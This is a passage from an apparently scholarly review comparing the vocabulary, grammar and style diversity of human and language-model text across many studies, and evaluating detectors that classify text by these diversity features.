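| Dispersion (lower is more varied) | 16.39 | 6.87 | 8.65 | 8.23 | 5.81 | 4.81 |

People and ChatGPT differed significantly on all six measures, and Kendro and colleagues interpreted every difference as greater diversity in ChatGPT's essays. Volume and abundance are weak evidence of greater diversity, since ChatGPT wrote more. The disparity result is odd because a higher score means that more words share a meaning, which would normally count as less variety.

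MATTR and dispersion provide the strongest evidence. In an average stretch of 50 words, people repeated a word about 11.5 times and ChatGPT 7 times. Repetitions within 20 words were less than half as common in ChatGPT's essays as in people's. The two results are not independent, since both statistics depend on how often words recur close together.

The two newer models, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini, were further from the human essays than the two older ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not differ significantly on MATTR, GPT-4.5 scored higher than both, and o4-mini scored highest. Length doesn't explain this order, because GPT-4.5 wrote the shortest machine essays and still had a higher MATTR than GPT-4, which wrote the longest. The 240 human essays ranged from 33.17 to 43.53 on MATTR, and the average essay by either of the newer models scored above that range.

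Native and non-native writers did not differ significantly on the six measures, and neither did writers with different levels of education. Average MATTR in the eight human groups ranged only from 38.31 to 38.73. A classifier that used the four measures that don't depend on length identified native speakers with 44% accuracy; guessing would give 50%. This eases the worry that a detector based on vocabulary would flag non-native writers more often. But Kendro and colleagues point out that the question needed only general knowledge, which may have given better-educated writers little chance to show a larger vocabulary. They also paid a flat rate, so people may have hurried, which could have hidden differences between the human groups and widened the gap to ChatGPT.

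A classifier using the same four measures distinguished human essays from ChatGPT essays with 97.2% accuracy on 72 essays held back for testing. It got one of the 46 human essays and one machine essay wrong. The false-alarm rate was therefore 2.2%, but with so few essays the true rate could be as high as about 11%. The test was also much easier than detecting an unknown model on an unknown topic, because the classifier had trained on essays by the same four models about the same question.

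### Why the sign changed

Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues (2023), in *AI, write an essay for me*, found that GPT-3.5's essays were less lexically diverse than students' essays, while GPT-4's were more diverse. They took 90 topics from an online forum where high-school students ask for feedback on their English, with one essay by a non-native student on each topic. They asked ChatGPT for an essay of about 200 words on every topic, using each model in turn. The average MTLD was 95.7 for the students, 75.7 for GPT-3.5 and 108.9 for GPT-4. Both models had the same topics and instructions and wrote about 250 words per essay, so the difference between them must come from the models.

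The difference between GPT-4 and the students is much less useful for detection than the difference in the TOEFL experiment. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the averages and spreads that Herbold and colleagues report imply an AUC of about 0.66 for MTLD, while the same calculation gives about 0.96 for MATTR in the essays of Kendro and colleagues.

GPT-3.5 scored as less varied than the students in one experiment and more varied than the online participants in the other. The two experiments used different statistics and different writers, and OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 several times. The models rank more consistently against each other than against people. Martínez, Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Words*, also found that GPT-4 was usually more varied than GPT-3.5 at the same settings. Most likely, the models' scores have risen over time, and when they overtook people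 depends on the people and the statistic.

*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026) had 18 more recent models write emails, essays, social media posts and workplace chat messages, and compared the texts' MTLD with that of older human texts of each kind. All 18 models had a higher average than people in all four kinds of writing. The human emails, sent by employees of the energy company Enron, averaged 101.5, while the model averages for email ranged from 107.3 (GPT-5.4 Mini) to 149.8 (Grok 4.5).

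This comparison is less controlled than the essay experiments, because the human texts were not answers to the same prompts. The tweets and chat messages were also very short, which may have lowered the human scores. Email is the fairest case, since the human messages had a median length of 90 words and the tasks typically asked for at most 110. But the Enron employees wrote real messages to colleagues decades ago, while the models answered invented requests.

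Whether human or machine text is more varied can still depend on the task. In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), people and models completed short sentences, and the human responses had the highest normalized word entropy, a measure of how evenly a group of responses uses its vocabulary. This is compatible with higher MATTR or MTLD within machine-written essays, but it means that machine text can't safely be assumed to be more varied in short posts.

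These experiments do not establish why scores rose. Raters may have preferred a rich vocabulary, as the theory allows, but companies could also have changed their training texts or default settings. Martínez and colleagues found that MATTR and MTLD rose steadily with the presence penalty, a setting that penalizes repetition. They also found that temperature made little difference below 1.4. They excluded output generated at 1.4 and above because it contained too many non-words.

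### Thirty answers are not thirty authors

A shared prompt removes the effect of the topic, but the 240 human essays came from 240 writers, while each set of 30 machine essays came from a single model. The human scores therefore varied more, with a standard deviation of MATTR between 1.6 and 2.1 within each human group and between 0.6 and 0.8 within each model. Thirty essays are enough to estimate a model's average on this prompt to within about 0.3 types, but they give no information about its average on another prompt, and neither would more essays on the same one. For conclusions about machine text in general, the sample is four models from one company, answering one question.

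Repeated answers can be nearly identical in places even if each has a rich vocabulary. Roongta and colleagues asked each model to do the same task up to ten times. Mistral Large ranked in the middle on MTLD, but on average about 92% of its answers to a task began with the same five words. Herbold and colleagues found that ChatGPT's essays on 90 different topics opened their final sections with the same phrase, "In conclusion".

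Comparisons of larger samples give similar results. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), vocabulary grew more slowly across a model's answers than across human answers. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) found that people together used about twice as many different dictionary entries as any one model, although several models combined used more than the people. This explains how Gude and colleagues could find low lexical diversity in pooled news text from newer models while single essays scored high.

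The prompt can also change the scores. Only 9 of the 44 studies in the survey by Terčon and Dobrovoljc used more than one prompt wording, and none of these examined how the wording affected the output's language. Martínez and colleagues did vary the instructions, using more than 500 essay topics and questions. Essays were generally more varied than answers to questions. Telling GPT-3.5 to answer as a five-year-old child lowered both MATTR and MTLD, while giving it the role of an adult of a particular age, sex or social class made little difference. The instruction to answer as a child also lowered variety in Llama 3 8B, but not in Mistral 7B.

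They also asked for answers in the style of a learned person with a rich vocabulary. This raised the variety of all the answers taken together, but hardly changed MATTR or MTLD within each answer. The answers seem to have differed more from one another in their words, without any one answer becoming much less repetitive. A bot's operator can give it such instructions, so a score measured with a plain request may not apply to its posts.

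In *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of 500 English texts from many genres and compared the models' continuations with the rest of each text. They asked the instruction-tuned models to continue in the same manner and style. On MATTR with a window of 100 words, some models, notably Anthropic's, came close to the human texts. The gap could be smaller than in the TOEFL experiment because of the prompts, the models, which date from 2025 or earlier, or the human writers, whose texts come from a reference corpus rather than from paid volunteers' essays. But the result clearly shows that the large gap in the TOEFL experiment isn't a fixed property of machine text.

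### Predictable but hard to compress

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, measured predictability and repetition in 200 texts from M4, a collection of human and machine text for testing detectors. They measured predictability by calculating each text's perplexity under GPT-2. They measured repetition by compressing each text with gzip, which replaces repeated strings of characters with short references to their earlier occurrence, and dividing the compressed size by the original size. This ratio is higher when a text repeats itself less.

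| | Human text | Machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity under GPT-2 | 40.0 | 30.2 |
| Compressed size divided by original size | 0.541 | 0.587 |

The machine texts were easier to predict but harder to compress. Both can be true because GPT-2 can predict a common phrase such as "once upon a time" the first time it occurs, whereas gzip has no built-in information about English and can only save space when something in the text repeats.

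A text can be more varied than another and still have lower perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts it better. Suppose one text consists of four different words, and the model gives each a probability of one half in its context. Its perplexity is 2, and its effective number of types (the Hill number of order 1) is 4. A second text consists of two words, each used twice, and the model gives every word a probability of one eighth. Its perplexity is 8, and its effective number of types is 2.

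Creanga and Dinu suggest that models choose likely continuations while using a wider vocabulary than people do. Garcés Arias and colleagues note that low entropy during generation does not necessarily mean low lexical diversity. A model can choose a likely word at every step and still rarely repeat itself, if the likely word keeps changing. Human text can also be repetitive but hard to predict, when the same few words recur in places where a model would assign them low probability.

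Length may account for part of the difference in compression. Gzip finds fewer repetitions in a short text, and the machine texts seem to have been shorter. In a related comparison, they contained about 50 verbs on average, against 62 in the human texts. The type-token ratio for verbs was 0.76 in the machine texts and 0.57 in the human texts. Under Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.6, cutting the human texts to 50 verbs would raise their ratio only to about 0.62. Length therefore explains little of the difference in verb ratios, but this doesn't show how much of the difference in compression it explains.

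The result is also weak evidence about current models, because most of the machine text came from BLOOMZ, an older open model. According to *MAGA-Bench* (2026), M4 had already reported a larger vocabulary for its machine texts than for its human ones, but that count combined several models. By contrast, one of the seven studies behind the older verdict in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey found BLOOMZ's output concise and repetitive. So even for BLOOMZ, whether machine text is more or less diverse than human text depends on the texts and the statistic.

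## Comparisons of grammar and of large collections

An essay written by a model can use a richer vocabulary than one written by a person and still repeat the same sentence structures, or reuse the same words as the model's other essays. Researchers look for this repetition by analysing grammar and by scoring many texts together. In most of these comparisons, human writing is more varied than model writing, though text length and the choice of prompt account for part of the gap.

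### The grammar of newspaper openings

Two studies compared the opening paragraphs of New York Times articles with paragraphs that models wrote from the same headlines and first three words. Both parsed the sentences with the English Resource Grammar, which is hand-built, distinguishes about 300 constructions and can analyse about 94% of well-edited English. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, by Zamaraeva and colleagues, used about 26,000 human sentences from late 2023 and early 2024 and the output of six older base models. The entropy of constructions was 3.342 for people and between 3.221 and 3.284 for the models, which is equivalent to 28 equally common constructions for people and 25 to 27 for the models. The gap is small, though too large to be chance in samples of this size.

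Pooling the output of all six models gave an entropy of 3.265, between the lowest and highest scores of the individual models. Pooling would have raised the entropy if the models had differed much, so they must have used nearly the same mix of constructions. People were less alike than the models, and the twelve journalists who had each written more than 100 of the sentences differed more from one another than from the models. Zamaraeva and colleagues suggest that a model writes like an average journalist. But journalists specialize in different subjects, while each model wrote about all of them, and this alone would make the models look more average.

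People used some rarer constructions more often than AI models did, such as participial clauses ("having tried that") and pairs of nouns without articles ("author and commentator"). These examples are only suggestive, because no single construction differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons.

Lexical types mostly gave the opposite order. Their entropy was 4.727 for people and 4.700 for the Falcon model, but it was higher than the human figure for the other five models, reaching 4.877. However, lexical types are grammatical classes, not words. The noun "law" belongs to two lexical types because it can stand alone or introduce a clause, as in "there is a law that...". Replacing "undermines" with "weakens" in one sentence and "erodes" in the next adds two words to the vocabulary but no lexical type, because all three are verbs that take a direct object.

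Dictionary entries are closer to vocabulary. In the same data, people used about twice as many entries as any one model but fewer than all six models combined, so mixing text from several models can hide how limited each one's vocabulary is.

Gude and colleagues repeated the comparison with articles from early 2025 and six newer instruction-tuned models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The human scores had hardly changed. The newer models scored lower than both people and the older models on constructions and lexical types, with a larger drop for lexical types. This is compatible with the higher vocabulary variety of single essays by recent models, because a text can use many different words from a few grammatical classes.

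The clearest change was in the sentences themselves:

| | People | Older base models | Newer tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per sentence | 22 | 18–19 | 26–30 |
| Sentences of 15 words or fewer | 32–33% | 35–39% | 1–4% |
| Sentence fragments | 12–13% | 10–13% | 2% |
| Sentences that the grammar could analyse | 93–95% | 96–98% | 98–99% |

Sentence lengths here count punctuation marks as words. If sentence lengths were independent, about 30% of three-sentence human paragraphs would contain no short sentence, compared with roughly 90% or more of those by the newer models. The absence of short sentences in one paragraph is therefore only weak evidence that a machine wrote it, but it would be strong evidence across fifty.

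The change may have causes other than instruction tuning. Gude and colleagues prompted the newer models to write as professional journalists and to produce one paragraph of several sentences, which may have discouraged fragments. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7 and removed unlikely words with both top-k and top-p rules, which narrows a model's output. Lack of information may also have contributed, because the models received only a headline, without the facts a journalist would have. The older models made up details and quotations. The newer ones tended to avoid names, dates and measurements, which Gude and colleagues attribute to caution about stating falsehoods. A bot given a full news story to rewrite might use a wider range of constructions.

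The diversity scores exclude sentences that the grammar cannot analyse, which made up 5% to 7% of human sentences but only about 2% of those by the newer models. If the excluded sentences contain unusual constructions, the scores understate how varied human grammar is.

### Recurring sentence patterns

Counting constructions requires a detailed grammar, which few languages have. *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (Shaib, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler method that needs only a program to label each word's part of speech. The paper defines a syntactic template as a sequence of four to eight such labels that recurs often in a collection. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" follow the same template, although they share only the word "a".

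Nine models summarized film reviews, news articles and medical studies, and the summaries were searched for six-word templates. The second figure in each cell is the number of templates per 100 words.

| | Human summaries | Model summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 46% contain a template; 4.0 | 95% on average; 4.1–15.1 |
| News | 36%; 1.3 | 90% on average; 2.4–4.2 |
| Medical studies | 83%; 4.9 | 88% on average; 1.1–5.2 |

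The percentages exaggerate the difference for film reviews, because a longer summary has more chances to contain a template. GPT-4o and the open model OLMo each used 4.1 templates per 100 words, and people used 4.0. The news summaries are better evidence of a difference, since every model used templates at about twice the human rate or more. In medical summaries, most models used templates at a lower rate than people. Shaib and colleagues point out that medical reviews are formulaic whoever writes them. A platform that judged accounts by their templates could therefore mistake people who write in a standard format for bots.

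Changing the sampling settings made little difference. Between 96% and 98% of OLMo's film summaries contained a template at every temperature and every top-p value from 0.8 to 0.95. The templates also seem to predate instruction tuning. Three quarters of them were among the 50,000 most common sequences of six labels in a sample of the text on which OLMo was first trained, compared with a third of other sequences from its output. This is partly to be expected, because a pattern common in one large body of English will probably be common in another. But it suggests that instruction tuning isn't needed to explain why models repeat certain sentence patterns.

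Shaib and colleagues do not claim that templates can detect machine text, and their measures require a large sample from each source. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) adapts these measures to single stories. It redefines "template rate" from the share of texts with at least one template to the share of a story's words that fall inside templates, so the two rates can't be compared.

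### Complex grammar is not varied grammar

In *Linguistic and Embedding-Based Profiling of Texts*, Zanotto and Aroyehun (2025) individually analysed 467,985 texts from RAID, a collection for testing detectors that covers eleven models and eight kinds of writing. They concluded that people tend to write simpler sentences than the models do. One of their measures was the depth of the dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. A sentence with clauses inside clauses has a deep tree. This finding doesn't conflict with the higher construction entropy of human news, because a writer who repeats one elaborate sentence structure would score high on depth and low on diversity.

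Tree depth also depends on the model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT wrote slightly shallower sentences than people did, with average depths of about 6.6 and 6.7, compared with 6.8 for people. GPT-2 produced the deepest trees, averaging 16.6, when it always picked the most probable word. Its sentences then averaged 80 words, probably because this setting produces repetitive loops.

The type-token ratio in the same texts depended heavily on the settings. It was 0.64 for people, while for the models it ranged from 0.10 for GPT-2 without sampling to 1.00 for MPT with a repetition penalty, which almost never repeated a word. GPT-4 scored 0.60 without sampling and 0.65 with it, and its texts were only slightly shorter than the human ones. A single GPT-4 text would therefore be hard to tell from a human one on this measure.

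### Replies that look richer until they are pooled

The studies so far score either single texts or whole collections. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, measured how vocabulary changes between the two. They had six models reply to the same posts as 1,186 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had joined the debate about the 2024 US presidential election. One prompt gave the model only the user's political leaning, and another gave it the user's name, profile and 30 earlier posts. Both asked for replies of at most 100 characters.

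Nudo and colleagues then removed links, hashtags, punctuation and very common words such as "the". They put the replies in random order, added them one by one to a growing text, and after each addition calculated Herdan's C, the logarithmic version of the type-token ratio. They averaged the curves from 100 random orders to reduce the effect of chance.

All the curves fall because a growing text repeats more of its words. The models generally scored higher than people after a few replies, especially for replies that supported one of the two parties, but lower after many. The ordinary type-token ratio showed the same pattern. In the full set of pro-Democratic replies, people used 3,039 types in 6,628 tokens, while the larger Mistral model, given only the user's leaning, used 1,927 types in 7,011 tokens.

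Usernames could have inflated the human vocabulary. About 98% of the human pro-Democratic replies mention another account, and Nudo and colleagues do not list mentions among the items they removed. But even if all 1,112 mentions in these replies were different names and counted as words, people would still have used 1,927 other types, as many as Mistral, in only 5,516 tokens. So this gap is real, although usernames could account for some of the smaller ones.

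Giving the models a user's earlier posts brought their vocabulary closer to people's. In pro-Republican replies, the larger DeepSeek model used 2,793 types in 12,748 tokens when given only the user's political leaning, and 3,671 in 11,782 when also given the user's posts. People used 4,434 in 11,550. With the posts, the smaller Mistral model used 5,185 types in 13,208 tokens, a slightly higher ratio than people's. A bot operator who copies real users' posting histories can therefore remove much, and sometimes all, of the difference.

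### Why the curves cross

The curves can cross because different words determine the score at different sizes. In a text of fifty words, most repetition comes from common words, so a writer who uses them more evenly scores higher. In a collection of a million words, nearly all the common words have already appeared, so any new types must be rare words. A writer who uses common words evenly but uses few rare ones will therefore score high on a short text and low on a large collection.

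Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, found this combination in machine text. They had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human documents while keeping the meaning, and added a ninth collection in which ChatGPT and people had answered the same questions. In each collection they ranked the words by frequency and measured how steeply frequency falls with rank, separately for the 2,000 most common words and for the rest. A steeper fall means that use is more concentrated on the higher-ranked words.

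Word frequency fell more gently in the models' text than in human text among common words, except in one of the nine collections, a set of scientific papers. Among rarer words, it fell more steeply in all nine. In a collection of informal questions and answers, the slope for common words was 1.06 in the human text and 0.95 in the model's, while for rarer words it was 1.65 and 1.85. The model's documents were also more varied on average when Huang and colleagues scored them one at a time. Differences in subject can't explain these results, because Llama 3 was rewriting the human documents.

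Heaps' law gives an idea of where the curves cross. Suppose a model uses 10% more types than people in the first 1,000 tokens, but the exponent $\beta$, which governs how fast vocabulary grows, is lower for the model by $\Delta$. People then catch up at

$$N^*=1000\times 1.1^{1/\Delta}$$

tokens. With a difference of 0.1, this happens after about 2,600 tokens. Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues (2026), in *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts*, estimated exponents of 0.539 for people and 0.522 for GPT-3.5 from answers to the same questions. With a difference that small, people would catch up only after about 270,000 tokens. A single account rarely posts that much, so in some cases its posts would never reach the size at which the human advantage appears.

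The other part of the explanation is that many people wrote the human replies, while each model wrote all of its own. The effect of the earlier posts in the experiment by Nudo and colleagues fits this account, since the posts gave the model different words to imitate for each user. Part of the human advantage therefore comes from combining many writers, so the gap may be much smaller for one account's posts than for a collection by hundreds of people.

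### Repeated phrases

The gap extends to phrases. Massaro (2026), in *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text*, counted sequences of one to four words in eight million tokens of human text and eight million from various models. The human text contained 122,758 distinct words and the machine text 46,260. About 11% of the four-word sequences in the human text repeated an earlier one, compared with 31% in the machine text. The phrase "one of the most" occurred 870 times in the human text and 2,787 times in the machine text.

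The texts in these collections were not written in response to the same prompts, so differences in subject may account for part of the gap. If the models received many similar prompts, that would also have made their phrases more repetitive.

Massaro also compared two single-author texts: a memoir that ChatGPT wrote in 2022 at the request of a human editor, and an equally long extract from *The Education of Henry Adams*, an American autobiography from the early twentieth century. Adams almost never repeated a four-word sequence. His ratio of types to tokens was 0.99, while ChatGPT's was 0.76. ChatGPT's memoir used "as an AI" 110 times. This shows that a model can be more repetitive than a person even when the human text comes from only one author. But this is a single pair of books, one by an early chatbot and the other by a celebrated stylist, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about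 recent models or ordinary writers.

### Style and meaning

Counts of words and phrases treat two texts as different even if they say the same thing in the same tone. Embeddings can avoid this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar numbers. What counts as similar depends on the training. In *emb-diversity*, Su, Velayuthan and colleagues (2026) used one embedding model for style and another for meaning to compare 826 human essays with 826 machine essays on the same questions.

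They summarized each collection with the Vendi score, which extends the effective number of types to items that partly resemble each other. For $n$ texts, it starts from a table of the similarities between all pairs, with 1 for identical texts. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of that table divided by $n$, the score is

$$\mathrm{VS}=\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i\ln\lambda_i\Big)$$

It is 1 when all the texts are identical and $n$ when they have nothing in common. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 score 1.22, whereas a plain count would give 2.

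| | Human essays | Machine essays |
|---|---|---|
| Vendi score, style | 3.3 | 1.57 |
| Vendi score, meaning | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Average distance between essays, style | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Average distance between essays, meaning | 0.825 | 0.824 |

The human essays differed from one another in style about four times as much as the machine essays did, but the two sets were almost equally varied in meaning. The similar variety in meaning is partly a result of the design, because both sets answered the same wide range of questions. It doesn't show that models have as many different ideas as people do about any one question. The style and meaning scores can't be compared with each other because they come from different embedding models.

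Using another style embedding, Zanotto and Aroyehun found instead that chat models in their data varied in style about as much as people. But their measure is the standard deviation of the texts' distances from the average style, so a collection in which every text is equally far from the average scores zero, even if the texts are very different from one another. Their texts also range from recipes to poetry, so much of the variation in style probably comes from the kind of writing. The essays of Su and colleagues are a better test of whether people and models differ in style when they do the same task.

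### Which way each measure points

In the table, "people" means that human text was more varied, and "models" means that machine text was. The first row comes from Kendro and colleagues' essay experiment.

| Measure | Unit of analysis | More varied | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATTR | One essay | Models | Kendro and colleagues |
| Type-token ratio | One text | Depends on settings; GPT-4 about equal to people | Zanotto and Aroyehun |
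| Herdan's C | A few short replies | Models, in general | Nudo and colleagues |
| Herdan's C | Hundreds of short replies | People, with exceptions | Nudo and colleagues |
| Types among words and four-word phrases | Eight million tokens | People | Massaro |
| Entropy of constructions | Tens of thousands of sentences | People | Zamaraeva and colleagues; Gude and colleagues |
| Entropy of lexical types (grammatical classes) | Tens of thousands of sentences | Most older base models | Zamaraeva and colleagues |
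| Entropy of lexical types (grammatical classes) | Tens of thousands of sentences | People, against newer tuned models | Gude and colleagues |
| Templates per word | 500 summaries | People for news and films, though barely for two models on films; mostly models for medicine | Shaib and colleagues |
| Vendi score for style | 826 essays | People | Su and colleagues |
| Vendi score for meaning | 826 essays | Nearly equal | Su and colleagues |

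## Classification experiments: detectors built on variety

To judge a single text, a detector has to turn its diversity scores into a verdict. Developers usually start from texts of known origin. They compute several features for each text, such as its type-token ratio and word entropy, and rescale every feature so that the average text scores 0 and a text one standard deviation above average scores 1. A training program then gives each feature a weight. In logistic regression, the simplest common method, the weighted features add up to one number, which a formula turns into the probability that a machine wrote the text:

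$$\hat y=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1x_1+\dots+\beta_kx_k)}}$$

Here the $x$ are the features and the $\beta$ are the weights. Suppose the type-token ratio has a weight of 2, entropy has a weight of 1, and $\beta_0$ is −2. A text that is 1.5 standard deviations above average on the type-token ratio and 0.5 above on entropy gets a sum of 1.5 and a probability of 0.82. A text with average entropy and a type-token ratio only 0.2 above average gets a sum of −1.6 and a probability of 0.17. The detector flags only the first text if the threshold is 0.5, and neither if it is 0.9. The right threshold depends on how harmful a false accusation is compared with a missed machine text.

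GLTR, released by Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush in 2019, was an early statistical tool for telling human from AI-generated text. It ranks all possible next words by the probability that GPT-2 gives them and counts how many of the text's actual words are in the top 10, 100 and 1,000. It therefore measures predictability rather than variety. In 2021, Fröhling and Zubiaga used features of the text itself to detect writing by GPT-2, GPT-3 and Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. Shan, Lee and Hao note in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) that classifiers using lexical diversity, the share of very common words, syntax and readability can compete with heavier neural models.

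### Fourteen features and eight models

Shan and colleagues tested how well such features work on text from newer models. Their corpus, GEN, contains 4,998 human texts of five kinds: Wikipedia articles, WikiHow instructions, research paper abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories. Eight open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters wrote another 39,916 texts of the same kinds. For each classifier, they drew equal numbers of human and machine texts, trained it on 80% of them, tested it on the rest and repeated this ten times.

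The 14 features include word entropy, lexical density, text length, sentence length, punctuation, the depth of the grammar tree and two readability scores. "Lexical diversity" in this paper is the plain type-token ratio of the whole text. "Burstiness" measures how unevenly words are used. It is calculated by counting how many times each different word occurs, then dividing the standard deviation of these counts by their mean. In terms of Hill numbers it equals $\sqrt{V/D_2-1}$, which is 0.66 for the sentence about the river.

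On average, the machine texts scored two standard deviations higher than the human texts on the type-token ratio and one standard deviation higher on entropy. If scores in both groups were normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold would classify about 84% of texts correctly using the type-token ratio alone and about 69% using entropy alone. With all 14 features together, accuracy reached 91.7%. The type-token ratio was among the five most useful features in 13 of the 14 classifiers that Shan and colleagues trained on different parts of the corpus, and entropy was in 12.

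Accuracy depended strongly on which model wrote the text, at 99.1% for Qwen 7B but 79.5% for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. For GPT-OSS 120B, burstiness and entropy were the most useful features, and the type-token ratio added nothing to the others. Classifiers trained on one kind of text at a time detected this model's text better, with an average accuracy of 90.2%, ranging from 84.2% for abstracts to 95.7% for stories. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from using a single set of weights for five kinds of writing.

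Shan and colleagues also tested two proprietary models, with 2,500 texts from each. Accuracy was 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. These figures may not be comparable with those for the open models, so they don't establish that proprietary models write more like people. Accuracy for Llama 8B was 97.8% in the main experiment but only 80.7% in a separate test with 1,000 prompts. A classifier with 14 weights shouldn't need more texts than that, so the drop probably reflects some other difference between the two tests, which may affect the proprietary results too. Settings can still be compared within the separate test, where raising Llama's temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 79.5%, so looser sampling made detection only slightly harder.

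Because the type-token ratio and entropy both depend on length, the classifier could in principle be measuring length. Three checks suggest otherwise:

- Removing the counts of words and sentences lowered accuracy only to 91.0%. This is weak evidence, because the type-token ratio and entropy still carry information about length.
- Shan and colleagues split the corpus into four groups by length and trained a classifier on each. Accuracy was between 90.2% and 95.3%, and the type-token ratio was the most useful feature in every group. This is the best of the three checks, although MATTR would have dealt with the problem more directly.
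- Removing the longest tenth of the texts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 91.6%.

The machine texts had both a higher type-token ratio and higher entropy, which a difference in length alone can't produce. Shorter texts tend to have a higher type-token ratio but lower entropy than longer ones.

### Human text that a model has edited

Many people use a model to improve their own writing rather than to write for them. Shan and colleagues had three of the open models edit 1,000 of the human texts, using 31 instructions such as "Paraphrase this", and analysed 273,420 edited versions. For each feature, they divided the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. On this scale, editing raised the type-token ratio by only 0.24 and lowered entropy by 0.28. Generation had raised both, so they conclude that editing leaves a different trace.

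Much of that difference may come from length, as the breakdown by type of edit suggests:

| Type of edit | Number of words | Type-token ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the text more concise | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.61 |
| Clarifying | −0.47 | +0.66 | −0.17 |
| Paraphrasing | −0.42 | +0.62 | −0.10 |
| Changing the tone | −0.27 | +0.49 | +0.12 |
| Correcting grammar | +0.03 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
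| Adding detail | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.47 |

The edits that shortened the text most also lowered entropy most, and adding detail raised it. GPT-OSS 120B's edits kept the word count roughly constant and raised entropy by 0.44. The overall loss of entropy therefore comes at least partly from shorter texts, and editing at constant length might well resemble generation more closely.

Shan and colleagues also report that editing sharply reduced lexical density, by 3.10 on the same scale. This figure is probably an error. In their breakdown, lexical density rose in seven of the eight types of edit and hardly changed in the eighth, so it can't have fallen sharply overall.

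They then compared the 14 features with EditLens, a neural network trained to measure how much a model has edited a text. The results below are for the larger of two versions of EditLens. The last two columns show the share of texts caught when the detector is allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the other group.

| Task | AUC, features | AUC, EditLens | Caught, features | Caught, EditLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
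| Generated text against human text | 0.97 | 1.00 | 91% | 99% |
| Edited text against human text | 0.80 | 0.97 | 34% | 91% |
| Generated text against edited text | 0.98 | 0.85 | 91% | 30% |

The features miss most edited text. EditLens had some advantage because the editing instructions came from its own test data, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. One reason for the gap is that EditLens processes the words themselves, while none of the 14 features tracks particular words. "Notably" was 27 times as frequent in edited text as in human text, and "consequently" was 21 times as frequent.

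Averaging the two detectors' scores worked less well for finding edited text than using EditLens alone. The AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.94, and the share of edited text caught fell from 91% to 71%. Averaging did help separate generated from edited text, reaching an AUC of 0.99.

A platform looking for bots can benefit from a detector that misses AI-edited text, because a post that someone asked a model to tidy up still comes from a person. A feature classifier trained to separate human from fully generated text flagged about 32% of the texts in which editing had changed 60% to 80% of the words, whereas EditLens flagged 94%. Using the feature classifier would therefore lead to fewer false accusations of automation, though still many.

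### Which features matter for which kind of text

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, tested a much larger set of 284 features in eleven groups, such as parts of speech, emotion words, readability and lexical richness. They used an updated version of MAGE, a collection of human and machine texts of ten kinds. To produce the machine texts, thirty models had each continued human texts from their first 30 words. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which also adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold.

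To find out which features mattered, the researchers removed one group at a time and retrained the classifier. They scored it by macro F1, which combines the share of each class's texts that the classifier identifies with the share of its labels for that class that are correct, then averages the results for human and machine text. When the test texts came from the same mixture as the training texts, the classifier scored 83.2% with all the features. Removing the lexical richness group lowered the score to 68.9%, while removing any other group lowered it by at most 1.5 percentage points.

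The next table shows how many percentage points the classifier lost without lexical richness, depending on whether it had trained on the same kind of text.

| Kind of text | Trained on this kind | Trained only on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| News articles (XSum) | 11.1 | 27.8 |
| Scientific writing | 9.5 | 22.1 |
| Stories written to a prompt | 6.3 | 21.8 |
| Descriptions of everyday situations | 2.6 | 17.7 |
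| Opinions from a debating forum | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Very short stories | 5.9 | 13.2 |
| Explanations on Reddit | 12.8 | 13.0 |
| Reviews on Yelp | 8.6 | 12.6 |
| Short news items (TLDR) | 9.9 | 10.4 |
| Encyclopedia passages (SQuAD) | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The other groups were much less consistent. When the detector was trained only on other kinds of text, removing the part-of-speech features lowered the result by 8.8 points for descriptions of everyday situations but raised it slightly for very short stories. Removing the grammatical structure features lowered the result by 4.4 points for Reddit explanations and raised it by 3.0 for the everyday descriptions. In GEN, too, the useful features varied with the kind of text: type-token ratio and length for abstracts, burstiness for stories, and lexical density for WikiHow and Reddit answers.

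The effect of lexical richness shouldn't be attributed entirely to diversity. The group contains three features: the type-token ratio, lexical density, and the number of words in a text that occur nowhere else in the training or test collection. Lexical density doesn't measure diversity, yet in GEN it was far more useful than the type-token ratio for Reddit answers, some of which came from a forum for simple explanations. It may also account for much of the 12.8-point loss on Reddit explanations in the table.

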